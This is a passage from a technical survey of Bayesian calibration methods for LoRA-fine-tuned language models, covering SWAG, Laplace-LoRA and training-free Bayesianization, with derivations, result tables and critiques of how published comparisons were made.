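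| Ordinary ensemble | 0.68 (78.0%) | 0.65 (76.8%) | 0.67 (77.5%) | 1.08 (57.6%) |
| SWA | 1.00 (81.2%) | 0.89 (77.0%) | 1.06 (82.7%) | 1.87 (63.5%) |
| SWAG | 0.60 (81.9%) | 0.79 (77.0%) | 0.62 (80.9%) | 1.12 (62.3%) |
| MultiSWA | 1.00 (83.3%) | 0.63 (78.8%) | 0.74 (83.7%) | 1.19 (67.3%) |
| MultiSWAG | 0.49 (82.8%) | 0.59 (79.2%) | 0.53 (83.7%) | 0.91 (66.5%) |

The 1.00 for MultiSWA on OpenBookQA is probably a mistake. It matches the SWA figure, including the standard error, even though MultiSWA had a much better Brier score (0.26 against 0.34). The other three datasets are safer for judging what each part of the method contributes.

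With averaging alone, the model was more accurate but much more overconfident. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose by almost six percentage points while NLL rose from 1.14 to 1.87. The extra training that SWA involves could explain much of this. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model for 5,000 steps without averaging and got 66.3% on ARC-Challenge with an NLL of 3.28, so averaging isn't needed to produce both high accuracy and severe overconfidence. Onal and colleagues didn't compare SWA with an ordinary model that received the same extra training, so their results can't separate the effect of averaging from that of the training.

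Adding the Gaussian to SWA lowered NLL on every dataset, by 0.10 to 0.75, and had little effect on accuracy. Much of this reduction only undid the harm from the SWA stage. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, a single SWAG run was better on OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy, about the same on ARC-Challenge and worse on CommonsenseQA.

Using five SWAG runs instead of one lowered NLL by a further 0.09 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on all four datasets. Five ordinary runs did hardly any better than one. Onal and colleagues conclude that the accuracy gain comes from combining SWA with several runs, since neither produces it alone. Five SWAG runs take five times as much training as one.

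The comparison also leaves out temperature scaling, so it shows that Gaussian sampling improves on uncorrected SWA but not whether it improves on SWA with temperature scaling. On OpenBookQA, SWA had 81.2% accuracy and an ECE of 14.9 percentage points, and a fitted temperature might have corrected much of that overconfidence with almost no extra computation.

### Copied figures for the Laplace approximation

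Onal and colleagues conclude that MultiSWAG performs about as well as Laplace-LoRA, the Laplace approximation for LoRA adapters. They state that they took the Laplace-LoRA results from Yang and colleagues instead of running the method themselves. They left out the ordinary model that Yang and colleagues started from, so the table adds it.

| NLL | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
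| Ordinary fine-tuning, Onal and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| SWAG, Onal and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| MultiSWAG, Onal and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues | 0.99 | 1.26 | 3.28 |
| Laplace-LoRA, Yang and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

On OpenBookQA, SWAG has a lower NLL than Laplace-LoRA, 0.60 against 0.65. But SWAG's ordinary baseline was 0.68 and Laplace-LoRA's was 0.99, so SWAG reduced NLL by only 0.08, while the Laplace approximation reduced it by 0.34. The larger reduction doesn't prove that the Laplace approximation is better, because a very overconfident model has more to correct. When Yang and colleagues used validation questions to choose when to stop training, Laplace-LoRA reduced NLL by only 0.09, from 0.71 to 0.62. A fair test would apply both methods to the same training runs.

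The baselines also differ in accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, ordinary fine-tuning reached 66.3% for Yang and colleagues but only 57.8% for Onal and colleagues. MultiSWAG's 66.5% therefore only matches Yang and colleagues' baseline.

### Results under distribution shift

Onal and colleagues tested the methods on unfamiliar questions by training on OpenBookQA and evaluating on both ARC sets and MMLU's law and computer science exams. The table again gives NLL, with accuracy in brackets.

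| Method | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Law | Computer science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.96 (60.2%) | 1.15 (50.7%) | 1.40 (34.4%) | 1.29 (42.8%) |
| SWA | 1.43 (66.5%) | 1.84 (56.0%) | 2.39 (40.4%) | 2.56 (46.2%) |
| SWAG | 1.02 (64.6%) | 1.28 (53.5%) | 1.64 (40.1%) | 1.60 (44.1%) |
| MultiSWAG | 0.86 (67.4%) | 1.05 (56.8%) | 1.42 (42.5%) | 1.37 (46.1%) |

A single SWAG run gave more correct answers than ordinary fine-tuning on all four sets, but its NLL and ECE were worse on all four. MultiSWAG improved NLL on the ARC questions, which resemble the training data, and made it slightly worse on the two exams. Giving each of four options 25% yields an NLL of 1.39, so none of these methods had a better NLL than uniform probabilities on the law questions. Onal and colleagues describe their approach as relatively robust to distribution shift, which is true of its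 accuracy, but only MultiSWAG comes close to being robust in calibration.

The copied Laplace figures are even more misleading here. Laplace-LoRA's accuracy on ARC-Easy is 78.5% and MultiSWAG's is 67.4%, but nearly all of that gap comes from the starting models, since Yang and colleagues' ordinary model already scored 77.7%.

Onal and colleagues also tested whether they could use high entropy to detect questions from outside the training set. SWAG was worse at this than ordinary fine-tuning on all four sets, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.84, compared with 0.78 to 0.92 for fine-tuning.

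### SWAG on language models in 2025 and 2026

Little work on SWAG for language models has appeared since then, and most of it comes from one group in Kraków. In *Minimal Ranks, Maximum Confidence*, Marszałek, Bałazy and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of weights that SWAG has to cover. They replaced the usual adapter with the product A·R·B, computed A and B once from the pretrained weights, and trained only the small square matrix R, which has 64 entries at rank 8.

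The researchers compared this smaller version with SWAG on a normal LoRA adapter, using RoBERTa-large, an older model that classifies text rather than writing it. The smaller version matched or beat normal SWAG on four classification tasks with 5 to 15 times fewer parameters. Normal SWAG's results varied considerably between runs, and its calibration got much worse on some tasks when it kept only two deviations instead of ten. The smaller version still worked well with two deviations, but not without the low-rank term.

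In a follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) ran both SWAG and the Laplace approximation on LLaMA2-7B. They repeat the copied Laplace-LoRA figures as a baseline, but also fitted both kinds of posterior themselves on the same type of small adapter. The table gives the NLL before and after each method at rank 64.

| Dataset | Laplace, before | Laplace, after | SWAG, before | SWAG, after |
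| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA | 1.16 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.30 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 1.46 |

The Laplace approximation ended with a lower NLL than SWAG on all three datasets. Its ECE on ARC-Challenge was 7.9 percentage points, against 20.5 for SWAG, but SWAG had the lower ECE on ARC-Easy. This comparison is better evidence than the copied figures, but the starting models still differ because the two methods need different amounts of initial training. On both ARC sets, SWAG started with a higher NLL and reduced it by more.

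Dubovik and colleagues also found that SWAG can raise uncertainty without making it more useful. They trained RoBERTa-large to judge whether sentences were grammatical, then gave it sentences from two unrelated tasks. Normal SWAG raised the average entropy on these sentences from 0.02 to 0.36 for one task and from 0.05 to 0.43 for the other. However, its AUROCs for telling unfamiliar sentences from familiar ones were 0.44 and 0.48, slightly worse than chance, while ordinary LoRA had 0.67 and 0.75. SWAG must have raised the entropy of familiar sentences as well. The part of the entropy that comes from disagreement between draws, which is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.45.

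*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) applies SWAG only to a language model's router, the component that decides which specialised subnetworks process each token. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) uses SWAG and MultiSWAG on LoRA adapters as baselines, but for models of scientific data rather than language. *BaRA* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten ways of fine-tuning the more recent Qwen2.5-7B, including ensembles and the Laplace approximation, but not SWAG. The evidence for SWAG on text-generating models therefore still comes mainly from LLaMA-2-7B, and only from multiple-choice questions.

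## Fitting a Laplace approximation around a fine-tuned adapter

Unlike SWAG, the Laplace approximation needs no extra training. It uses the curvature of the training loss around the trained weights to estimate how far each weight can vary. The more slowly the loss rises in a direction, the more the weights can change in that direction and still fit the data about as well.

Daxberger and colleagues trace the Laplace approximation to the 18th century and credit the physicist David MacKay with bringing it to neural networks. Yang and colleagues made it practical for a 7-billion-parameter language model with Laplace-LoRA, which applies the approximation only to the adapter's weights.

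### From curvature to a Gaussian over the weights

The method starts from the logarithm of the posterior. Leaving out a constant, this is

L(θ) = log P(D | θ) + log P(θ).

The prior P(θ) is the usual Gaussian centred on zero, with a variance of 1/λ for every weight. A larger prior precision λ holds the weights closer to zero.

Training with a penalty on large weights searches for the peak of L, usually written θ_MAP (for "maximum a posteriori"). The slope at a peak is zero, so a second-order Taylor expansion around it has no linear term:

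L(θ) ≈ L(θ_MAP) − ½ · (θ − θ_MAP)ᵀ · H · (θ − θ_MAP).

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of −L, which measures curvature. The exponential of a downward parabola is a Gaussian, so the approximate posterior is

P(θ | D) ≈ N(θ_MAP, Σ), with Σ = H⁻¹ and H = H_data + λI.

Suppose the curvature from the data is 96 for one trained weight, and λ is 4. The weight's variance is 1/(96 + 4) = 0.01, so its standard deviation is 0.1. If another weight has no effect on the training loss, its curvature from the data is zero, so its variance is 1/4, which comes entirely from the prior.

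In practice the trained weights are not exactly at the peak. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned with no weight penalty and added the prior afterwards, so the slope of L at their weights was not quite zero, and the formula omits that slope. The Gaussian also describes only one peak, while an ensemble or MultiSWAG can cover several.

### The Fisher matrix

A neural network's loss can curve the wrong way in some directions, which would imply a negative variance. Most implementations therefore replace H_data with the Fisher matrix,

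F = Σ_n E_y [g · gᵀ], with g = ∇_θ log P(y | x_n, θ).

The sum is over the training inputs x_n, and the expectation is over answers y drawn from the model's own probabilities. Since F is a sum of squares, it can't produce a negative variance. Computing the curvature requires the training inputs but not their labels.

The Fisher matrix measures almost no curvature when an overfitted model is almost certain of all its training answers. A two-option question to which the model gives probabilities p and 1 − p contributes curvature in proportion to p · (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.001 when p is 99.9%. With so little curvature, the width of the Gaussian depends mainly on λ. The correction can then be very strong, but it may be a poor guide to which answers are doubtful.

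### Factoring the matrix layer by layer

The full Fisher matrix of an adapter is too large to store. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) shrinks it by ignoring correlations between weights in different matrices and compressing the block that remains for each matrix.

Consider a matrix with input a and output b, and let g now stand for the gradient of the log-probability with respect to b alone. The gradient for the weight in row i and column j is g_i · a_j. The block is therefore a sum of products of inputs and gradients, and KFAC replaces the average of these products with a product of averages:

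F_layer ≈ N · E[a·aᵀ] ⊗ E[g·gᵀ].

N is the number of training examples, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other.

For an adapter matrix A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, the full block would have about 1.07 billion entries, while the two factors have 16.8 million and 64. The larger factor has as many entries as the frozen matrix beside the adapter, so storing it would cancel the memory savings of LoRA. Yang and colleagues keep only its ten strongest directions, which takes 40,960 numbers. They never form the large factor. Instead, they add each new vector as an eleventh column to the ten they have and keep the ten strongest directions of the result.

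Treating A and B as unrelated can overstate the variance of their product, which is all the model uses. For example, suppose A and B are single numbers, both equal to 1, the data give their product a curvature of 100, and λ is 1. The product's variance is about 0.01 when the correlation between A and B is included and about 0.02 when it is ignored. A larger λ can offset some of this increase. Dropping correlations within each matrix as well makes the approximation worse. When Yang and colleagues kept only one variance per weight, the method no longer improved calibration consistently.

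### From weights to logits

A Gaussian over 6 million weights is of little use until it says something about an answer. The obvious approach is to average over several draws of the weights, as SWAG does. Daxberger and colleagues warn that this can perform poorly with a Fisher-based Gaussian. The Fisher matrix matches the curvature of a simplified model, in which the logits are a linear function of the weights, so it is more consistent to predict with that simplified model too:

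f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ_MAP) + J(x)ᵀ · (θ − θ_MAP).

J(x) contains the gradient of each option's logit with respect to every adapter weight. A linear function of a Gaussian is also Gaussian, so the logits have mean f(x, θ_MAP) and covariance

Λ(x) = J(x)ᵀ · Σ · J(x).

With a single weight, the variance of the logit is the squared slope times the variance of the weight. Suppose the weight has a variance of 0.01, as above, and the model answers two yes-or-no questions. For both, the logit of "yes" exceeds that of "no" by 2. This difference changes by 5 per unit of weight on the first question and by 30 on the second, so its variance is 25 · 0.01 = 0.25 on the first and 900 · 0.01 = 9 on the second.

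The final step is to average the probability of "yes" over this Gaussian. For two options, the probit approximation gives a simple formula:

average probability ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + π·v/8)),

where m is the mean of the logit difference and v is its variance.

| | Mean | Variance | Probability before | Averaged probability | Equivalent temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.05 |
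| Question 2 | 2 | 9 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 2.13 |

The square root acts as a temperature that depends on the question. A single calibration temperature would give both questions the same confidence. If the variances are meaningful, the Laplace approximation can therefore improve the ranking of answers as well as their average confidence.

For more than two options, Yang and colleagues draw random logits from the Gaussian, apply the softmax to each draw and average the results. This takes little computation, since each draw consists of a few logits rather than millions of weights. It also accounts for the covariance between options, which can change the confidence substantially. Suppose the logits of "yes" and "no" each have a variance of 9 and their covariance is 8.875. Their difference has a variance of only 9 + 9 − 2 · 8.875 = 0.25, so the confidence should be 0.87. The usual extension of the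 probit formula to several options uses only each logit's own variance and gives 0.72. In Yang and colleagues' tests, shortcuts that ignored the covariance often did worse than sampling the logits jointly.

With more than two options, averaging can change which one has the highest probability, so a few answers may change even though the weights stay the same.

### Setting the prior precision

The user still has to choose λ, and there are two ways to do it.

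One uses only the training set. The evidence is the probability of the training answers averaged over all weights that the prior allows, and the Laplace approximation gives a formula for it:

log P(D) ≈ L(θ_MAP) + ½ · log det Σ + constant.

Here L includes the prior's own normalising term, which depends on λ. A very large λ makes the trained weights implausible, since the prior expects them to be near zero. A very small λ spreads the prior over a huge range of weights, most of which fit the data badly. If f_i is the curvature from the data in direction i, the evidence is highest where

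λ · ‖θ_MAP‖² = Σ_i f_i / (f_i + λ).

Each term on the right is close to 1 if the data determine the weights along that direction and close to 0 if the prior does. If the data determine the weights along about 50 directions and the squared length of the trained weights is 10, λ is about 5. Yang and colleagues find the maximum with 100 small gradient steps.

The other way is to hold out some labelled questions and pick the λ that gives the lowest NLL on them. Yang and colleagues compute the mean logits and gradients for these questions once, then adjust λ over 1,000 steps. This allows a clean comparison with temperature scaling, because both methods fit one number to the same labels and either number can lower overall confidence. Any advantage for the Laplace approximation should therefore come mostly from adjusting confidence by different amounts on different questions.

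### Results on LLaMA-2-7B

Yang and colleagues tested Laplace-LoRA on LLaMA-2-7B in 2023, using rank-8 adapters and six multiple-choice or true/false datasets. In one experiment, they trained on all the available data, stopped at 5,000 steps and set λ from the evidence. The table gives the test NLL. "Last-layer" means only the adapter on the output layer is uncertain.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Ensemble of three adapters | Last-layer Laplace | Full Laplace |
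| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winogrande-small | 3.15 | 2.46 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Winogrande-medium | 1.51 | 1.18 | 1.45 | 0.63 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.28 | 2.32 | 1.21 | 0.88 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.26 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

On Winogrande-small, the ECE fell from 31.2 to 2.1 percentage points, while the ensemble only lowered it to 24.7. BoolQ has more than 9,000 training examples, so there was little overconfidence to remove, and averaging the last three checkpoints did slightly better on BoolQ, with an NLL of 0.33. The results also held for Mistral-7B, where the full Laplace approximation had the best NLL on all six tasks and the best ECE on three.

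On Winogrande-small, the full method lowered NLL from 3.15 to 0.60, but most of that gain came from lowering confidence in general, and little from telling right answers from wrong ones. The model was right on 67.3% of the questions. Assigning every answer a confidence of 67.3% would give an ECE of zero and an NLL of 0.63, only slightly worse than the full method's.

In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues held out 20% of the training data to choose the checkpoint and to fit either λ or a calibration temperature. The table gives ECE in percentage points, with NLL in brackets.

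| Task | Fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace | Full Laplace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winogrande-small | 30.8 (2.75) | 12.8 (0.68) | 11.6 (0.68) | 7.8 (0.66) |
| Winogrande-medium | 24.9 (2.43) | 6.3 (0.58) | 3.8 (0.56) | 4.8 (0.55) |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 (1.64) | 4.6 (0.90) | 5.6 (0.94) | 7.5 (0.86) |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9 (0.54) | 4.7 (0.43) | 4.2 (0.44) | 3.4 (0.41) |
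| OpenBookQA | 9.8 (0.71) | 7.2 (0.67) | 5.4 (0.66) | 3.5 (0.62) |
| BoolQ | 7.4 (0.43) | 2.5 (0.35) | 1.7 (0.35) | 1.9 (0.34) |

The full Laplace approximation had a lower NLL than temperature scaling on every task, but by only 0.01 to 0.05. Fitting one temperature achieved at least 85% of the Laplace approximation's NLL reduction on five of the six tasks, but less than half on OpenBookQA. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling had the lower ECE. With the older classification models RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, the two methods' NLLs differed by at most 0.02 on each of six tasks.

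So the variances add only a little information about individual questions on these tasks. Neither method did well on Winogrande-small, where a constant confidence of 67% would again have given a lower NLL (0.63) than either.

Holding out data did little harm in Yang and colleagues' tests, although the evidence can be used to choose λ without held-out labels. The fine-tuned model's accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points, and the full Laplace approximation had a lower NLL on four of the six tasks when λ was chosen using held-out questions. Part of that improvement came from choosing a better checkpoint. The NLL was worse only on Winogrande-small, where just 128 of the 640 training examples were held out.

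### Questions unlike the training data

A Bayesian method should be most useful on unfamiliar questions. The training data constrain the weights that matter for these questions less tightly, so the variance of the logits should rise. A temperature fitted on familiar questions can't reflect this added uncertainty, because it divides the logits by the same number for every question.

Yang and colleagues tested this with the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, keeping the temperature and λ they had fitted there. The ARC questions are similar to OpenBookQA, while the last four rows are university and professional subjects from MMLU. The table again gives ECE, with NLL in brackets.

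| Test questions | Fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace | Full Laplace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 12.2 (0.95) | 9.4 (0.90) | 6.5 (0.88) | 5.5 (0.85) |
| ARC-Easy | 8.6 (0.69) | 6.3 (0.66) | 4.9 (0.64) | 3.1 (0.62) |
| Computer science | 22.0 (1.40) | 16.4 (1.31) | 12.6 (1.28) | 14.5 (1.26) |
| Engineering | 20.7 (1.42) | 16.1 (1.32) | 12.6 (1.27) | 12.8 (1.27) |
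| Law | 28.4 (1.81) | 22.7 (1.65) | 15.7 (1.49) | 23.9 (1.68) |
| Health | 23.2 (1.48) | 17.4 (1.36) | 15.3 (1.31) | 17.6 (1.35) |

The full method was better than temperature scaling on the similar questions. On the four distant subjects, its average ECE was 17.2, against 18.2 for temperature scaling, but on law the full method was worse by both measures. The temperature scaling results on the distant subjects had large standard deviations between runs, of about five points. The Laplace results on the shifted questions have standard deviations of zero, which suggests they come from a single run.

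Last-layer Laplace had the lowest ECE on all four distant subjects, even though it treats far fewer weights as uncertain. But all the methods remained badly overconfident on these subjects, and on law none had a better NLL than uniform probabilities would give (1.39). The extra variance on unfamiliar questions therefore helps less than the theory suggests.

### A puzzling reproduction on Llama-3.1-8B

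A later test appears to show that the Laplace approximation can do serious harm. In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used Laplace-LoRA as a baseline on the newer Llama-3.1-8B. They trained adapters for five passes over the same six datasets, with a very small weight penalty, and then fitted the approximation to the trained adapters. The NLL fell from 0.99 to 0.56 on Winogrande-small, where adapters trained without the penalty scored 0.88, but rose from 0.46 to 1.04 on ARC-Easy.

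An NLL of 1.04 is hard to reconcile with the other results for ARC-Easy. The model was right on 90.7% of the questions and its ECE was 5.3 points, so its average confidence must have been at least 85%. For the NLL to reach 1.04, the model would have to assign extremely high confidence to its wrong answers, far higher than before the correction. Averaging over uncertain logits normally lowers confidence.

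The most likely reason is a scoring error. Many software libraries calculate NLL with a function that takes logits and applies the softmax itself. If the function is given probabilities instead, it applies a second softmax, which flattens them. With five options, even a model that was always right and completely certain would then have an NLL of 0.90.

We can check this explanation by assuming that the corrected model has the same confidence on every question, equal to its accuracy, and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other options. The last two columns show the NLL it would then have with one softmax and with two.

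| Task | Options | ECE before and after | NLL before | Reported NLL after | Expected, one softmax | Expected, two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winogrande-small | 2 | 18.7, 4.2 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Winogrande-medium | 2 | 14.3, 3.5 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BoolQ | 2 | 8.4, 1.9 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 12.2, 8.9 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
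| ARC-Challenge | 5 | 15.8, 9.3 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 0.78 | 1.21 |
| ARC-Easy | 5 | 6.6, 5.3 | 0.46 | 1.04 | 0.44 | 1.06 |

The reported values are within 0.03 of the two-softmax column on all six tasks. Applying softmax twice by mistake would also explain why the NLL fell on every task with two options and rose on every task with more, since a second softmax worsens the predictions more when there are more options. No plausible effect of the method itself would produce this pattern, though the match doesn't prove that the mistake happened.

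The ECE can't have the same problem, because flattened probabilities would have made it very large on the tasks with four or five options, and it fell on all six tasks. By this measure, the reproduction supports Yang and colleagues' finding on a newer model, although the improvements on ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA are modest.

### Cheap to fit, expensive to use

Fitting the approximation adds little memory or time to fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues measured an increase in memory of about 1% to 5%. On Winogrande-small, for example, the peak rose from 8.34 to 8.43 gigabytes. They collected the curvature ten times during each run, although once is enough. A single collection would have added between 16 seconds and about two minutes to runs that took 2.3 to 4.7 hours.

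Each prediction requires new gradients, because the covariance Λ(x) depends on J(x), which changes with every question. Computing them takes a forward pass that stores the model's activations, then one backward pass for each answer option. A backward pass through mostly frozen weights takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so a question with four options takes about five times as much computation as an ordinary answer. With a 6-million-parameter adapter, the gradients for that question contain 24 million numbers. Systems that serve language models to users generally run only forward passes and don't keep the activations needed for a backward pass.

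Written answers are much harder still, because LLaMA-2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 32,000 and computing a separate gradient for every vocabulary entry is infeasible. This is one reason the evidence for linearised Laplace-LoRA comes from multiple-choice questions and classification. The method suits a reward model better, because a reward model outputs a single score and so needs only one gradient per input.

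### Only the last layer

Last-layer Laplace avoids most of this computation. It treats only the output layer's weights as uncertain, so the gradients can be computed from that layer's input activations without a backward pass through the rest of the network. In an ordinary network, the logits are also linear in these weights, so linearising the model involves no approximation. With a LoRA adapter on the output layer, linearisation is approximate because the logits depend on the product of two uncertain matrices.

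How well last-layer Laplace works seems to depend on how the user sets λ. When λ was set using the evidence, it barely helped on Winogrande-medium, lowering the NLL from 1.51 to 1.45. When λ was set using held-out questions, it lowered the NLL from 2.43 to 0.56, almost matching the full method. The two results come from different checkpoints, but such a large gap suggests that using the evidence gave a poor λ, not that the last layer contributes too little. Users who can hold out some labelled questions therefore lose little by treating only the last layer as uncertain.

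### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies the Laplace approximation to the experts themselves, so it needs no adapter. The method treats the second of each expert's two weight matrices as uncertain. Only the experts that process a token contribute to the variance of its logits. Both KFAC factors are large here, whereas a LoRA matrix has one small factor, so the method keeps only the strongest directions of each factor. With ten directions per factor, the largest matrix to invert for each expert is 100 by 100.

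The method is a sensible extension, but the reported results can't be used as evidence. For Qwen1.5-MoE, the paper reports that the ECE on Winogrande-small fell from 31.2 to 3.1 and the NLL from 3.15 to 0.55. The "before" figures are identical to Yang and colleagues' results for LLaMA-2-7B, a different model. The fine-tuned model's accuracy, ECE and NLL on the other four tasks that the two papers share are also identical.

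The results for the other model, DeepSeekMoE-16B, have a similar problem. On Winogrande-small, all six methods score exactly 3.0 percentage points higher in accuracy than they do on Qwen. On Winogrande-medium, the difference is exactly 1.0 point for all six. Separate training runs on another model would be very unlikely to produce identical differences across methods.

Dialameh and colleagues also report that calibration suffers most when the method skips the first quarter of the layers. That would count against treating only the last layer as uncertain, but the doubts about the main results make it hard to give this finding much weight.

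### Versions that need no fine-tuning

The Laplace approximation can also be centred on a model's released weights, given suitable data for measuring the curvature. In 2024, Baumann and colleagues did this for vision-language models such as CLIP, which convert images and captions into vectors and compare them by cosine similarity. Without training the model further, they fitted a Gaussian over the weights of the last layers of the image and text networks, and derived a formula for the resulting uncertainty in the similarity.

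Jiang and Park (2026), in *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, apply the idea to models that write text by gradually filling in a masked sequence. At each step, such a model chooses tokens for some positions and leaves others for later, and an early mistake affects every later step. Jiang and Park use the Laplace approximation to find the positions where the model is least uncertain.

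The LoRA adapters attached to the released model are never trained. Their matrix B stays at zero, so the product B·A is zero and the centre of the Gaussian is exactly the original model. Changing A then has no effect on the output, so the data provide no curvature for A and its variance comes entirely from the prior. The released weights also needn't be a peak of the posterior for the data used to measure curvature, so this is a Laplace approximation only in a loose sense.

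To generate text, Jiang and Park sample ten sets of adapter weights, average the resulting token probabilities and fill the positions where entropy is lowest. This requires running the model repeatedly but avoids computing gradients during use. They measure confidence in a whole answer by its length-normalised probability.

On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the most accurate setting lowered the ECE of the 7-billion-parameter model Dream from 29.2 to 23.5 percentage points with almost no change in accuracy. The best-calibrated setting lowered it to 16.3, while accuracy fell from 57.6% to 56.7%. The same Gaussian, without refitting, also lowered the ECE on HumanEval from 30.9 to 20.2.

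On other tasks, some of the benefit came from the new order of filling positions rather than from the uncertain weights. On GSM8K, ordering positions by the original model's entropy cut the ECE from 10.0 to 7.1, and the best Laplace setting lowered it only slightly further, to 6.5. On small Sudoku puzzles, the Laplace approximation did not improve on the simpler ordering. Jiang and Park did not compare these methods with temperature scaling, which might have corrected much of the overconfidence on the programming tasks.

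The added time depends on how many layers are uncertain. On HumanEval, generation took 13.4 minutes with the standard method, 17 to 22 minutes with one uncertain layer, and 29 to 53 minutes with four. More uncertain layers did not reliably improve the results, so one was often the better choice.

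## Adding random noise to trained weights without further training

Training-free Bayesianization (TFB), which Shi and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, adds random noise to a trained LoRA adapter and searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's performance almost unchanged. This only requires running the model forwards, whereas the Laplace approximation needs gradients to measure curvature.

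### How TFB sets the noise

TFB works on the two adapter matrices, B and A, in five steps:

1. Decompose B by singular values, B = U·diag(d)·Vᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the layer's output, and d_i measures how strongly B stretches its input along direction i.
2. Replace the pair with B′ = U·diag(d) and A′ = Vᵀ·A. Their product is still B·A, so the model behaves exactly as before.
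3. Add independent Gaussian noise to every entry of A′, with a standard deviation of σ/d_i in row i. B′ stays fixed.
4. Search for the largest σ that keeps performance on a set of "anchor" examples within a tolerance. All layers share the same σ.
5. To answer a question, draw ten noisy versions of the adapter, run the model once with each, and average the probabilities.

Suppose B has singular values 2 and 0.5, and σ is 0.01. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01/2 = 0.005 in the first row of A′ and 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 in the second. B′ then multiplies the rows by 2 and 0.5, so the layer's full weight matrix gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both directions.

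Without the division by d_i, the noise's effect would depend on how training split the update between the two matrices. Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the model unchanged, but it would double the effect of equal-sized noise in A. The division makes less difference to calibration. In one comparison, it lowered the ECE on Winogrande-small from 9.2 to 8.2 percentage points but raised it on ARC-Challenge from 6.0 to 6.5.

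To search for σ, Shi and colleagues used 500 training questions as anchors and the model's own answers as labels, so the method needs no labelled data. They allowed the NLL to change by up to 0.3%. For example, if the anchor NLL is 0.400, the limit is 0.0012, and the noisy model's average NLL must stay between 0.3988 and 0.4012. The search starts with σ between 0.001 and 0.015 and halves that range five times. The table shows an invented case in which the NLL rises with the square of σ and reaches the limit at σ = 0.01.

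| Step | σ tried | Anchor NLL | Within tolerance? | Remaining range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0080 | 0.40077 | yes | 0.0080 to 0.0150 |
| 2 | 0.0115 | 0.40159 | no | 0.0080 to 0.0115 |
| 3 | 0.0098 | 0.40114 | yes | 0.0098 to 0.0115 |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 0.40135 | no | 0.0098 to 0.0106 |
| 5 | 0.0102 | 0.40125 | no | 0.0098 to 0.0102 |

The largest σ that passed is 0.0098. Near a minimum of the loss, the rise in NLL depends on the average curvature over all the directions that receive noise. TFB therefore captures only this average, while the Laplace approximation gives less variance to directions in which the loss rises steeply.

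### What the theorem covers

Variational inference picks a distribution over weights from a simple family. It minimizes the expected loss plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for differing from the prior. The generalised version gives the penalty an adjustable weight λ. TFB's family has only one free number, so the problem is to choose the σ that minimizes

L(σ) + λ · KL(σ),

where L(σ) is the average NLL with noise of size σ. For M noisy weights and a prior with standard deviation σ_p,

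KL(σ) = M · [log(σ_p/σ) − ½ + σ²/(2σ_p²)].

This penalty shrinks as σ grows towards σ_p, but too much noise raises the loss. Shi and colleagues prove that for every positive λ there is a limit on L(σ) such that the largest σ that keeps L(σ) within that limit also solves the variational problem.

One of the theorem's two main conditions is that L(σ) is convex for small σ, which is plausible if the trained weights are near a minimum of the loss on the anchor data. Labelled questions from outside the training set can cause a different problem, because noise often lowers an overconfident model's NLL on them. The theorem only limits how high the NLL can go, but the search rejects changes in either direction, so it could reject noise for improving the NLL by more than 0.3%. Using the model's own answers as labels largely avoids this, since noise mostly makes those answers less likely.

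Second, the prior must be centred on the trained weights, so unlike an ordinary prior, it depends on the data. The penalty therefore does not measure how far fine-tuning moved the weights, and the theorem concerns only the width of the distribution.

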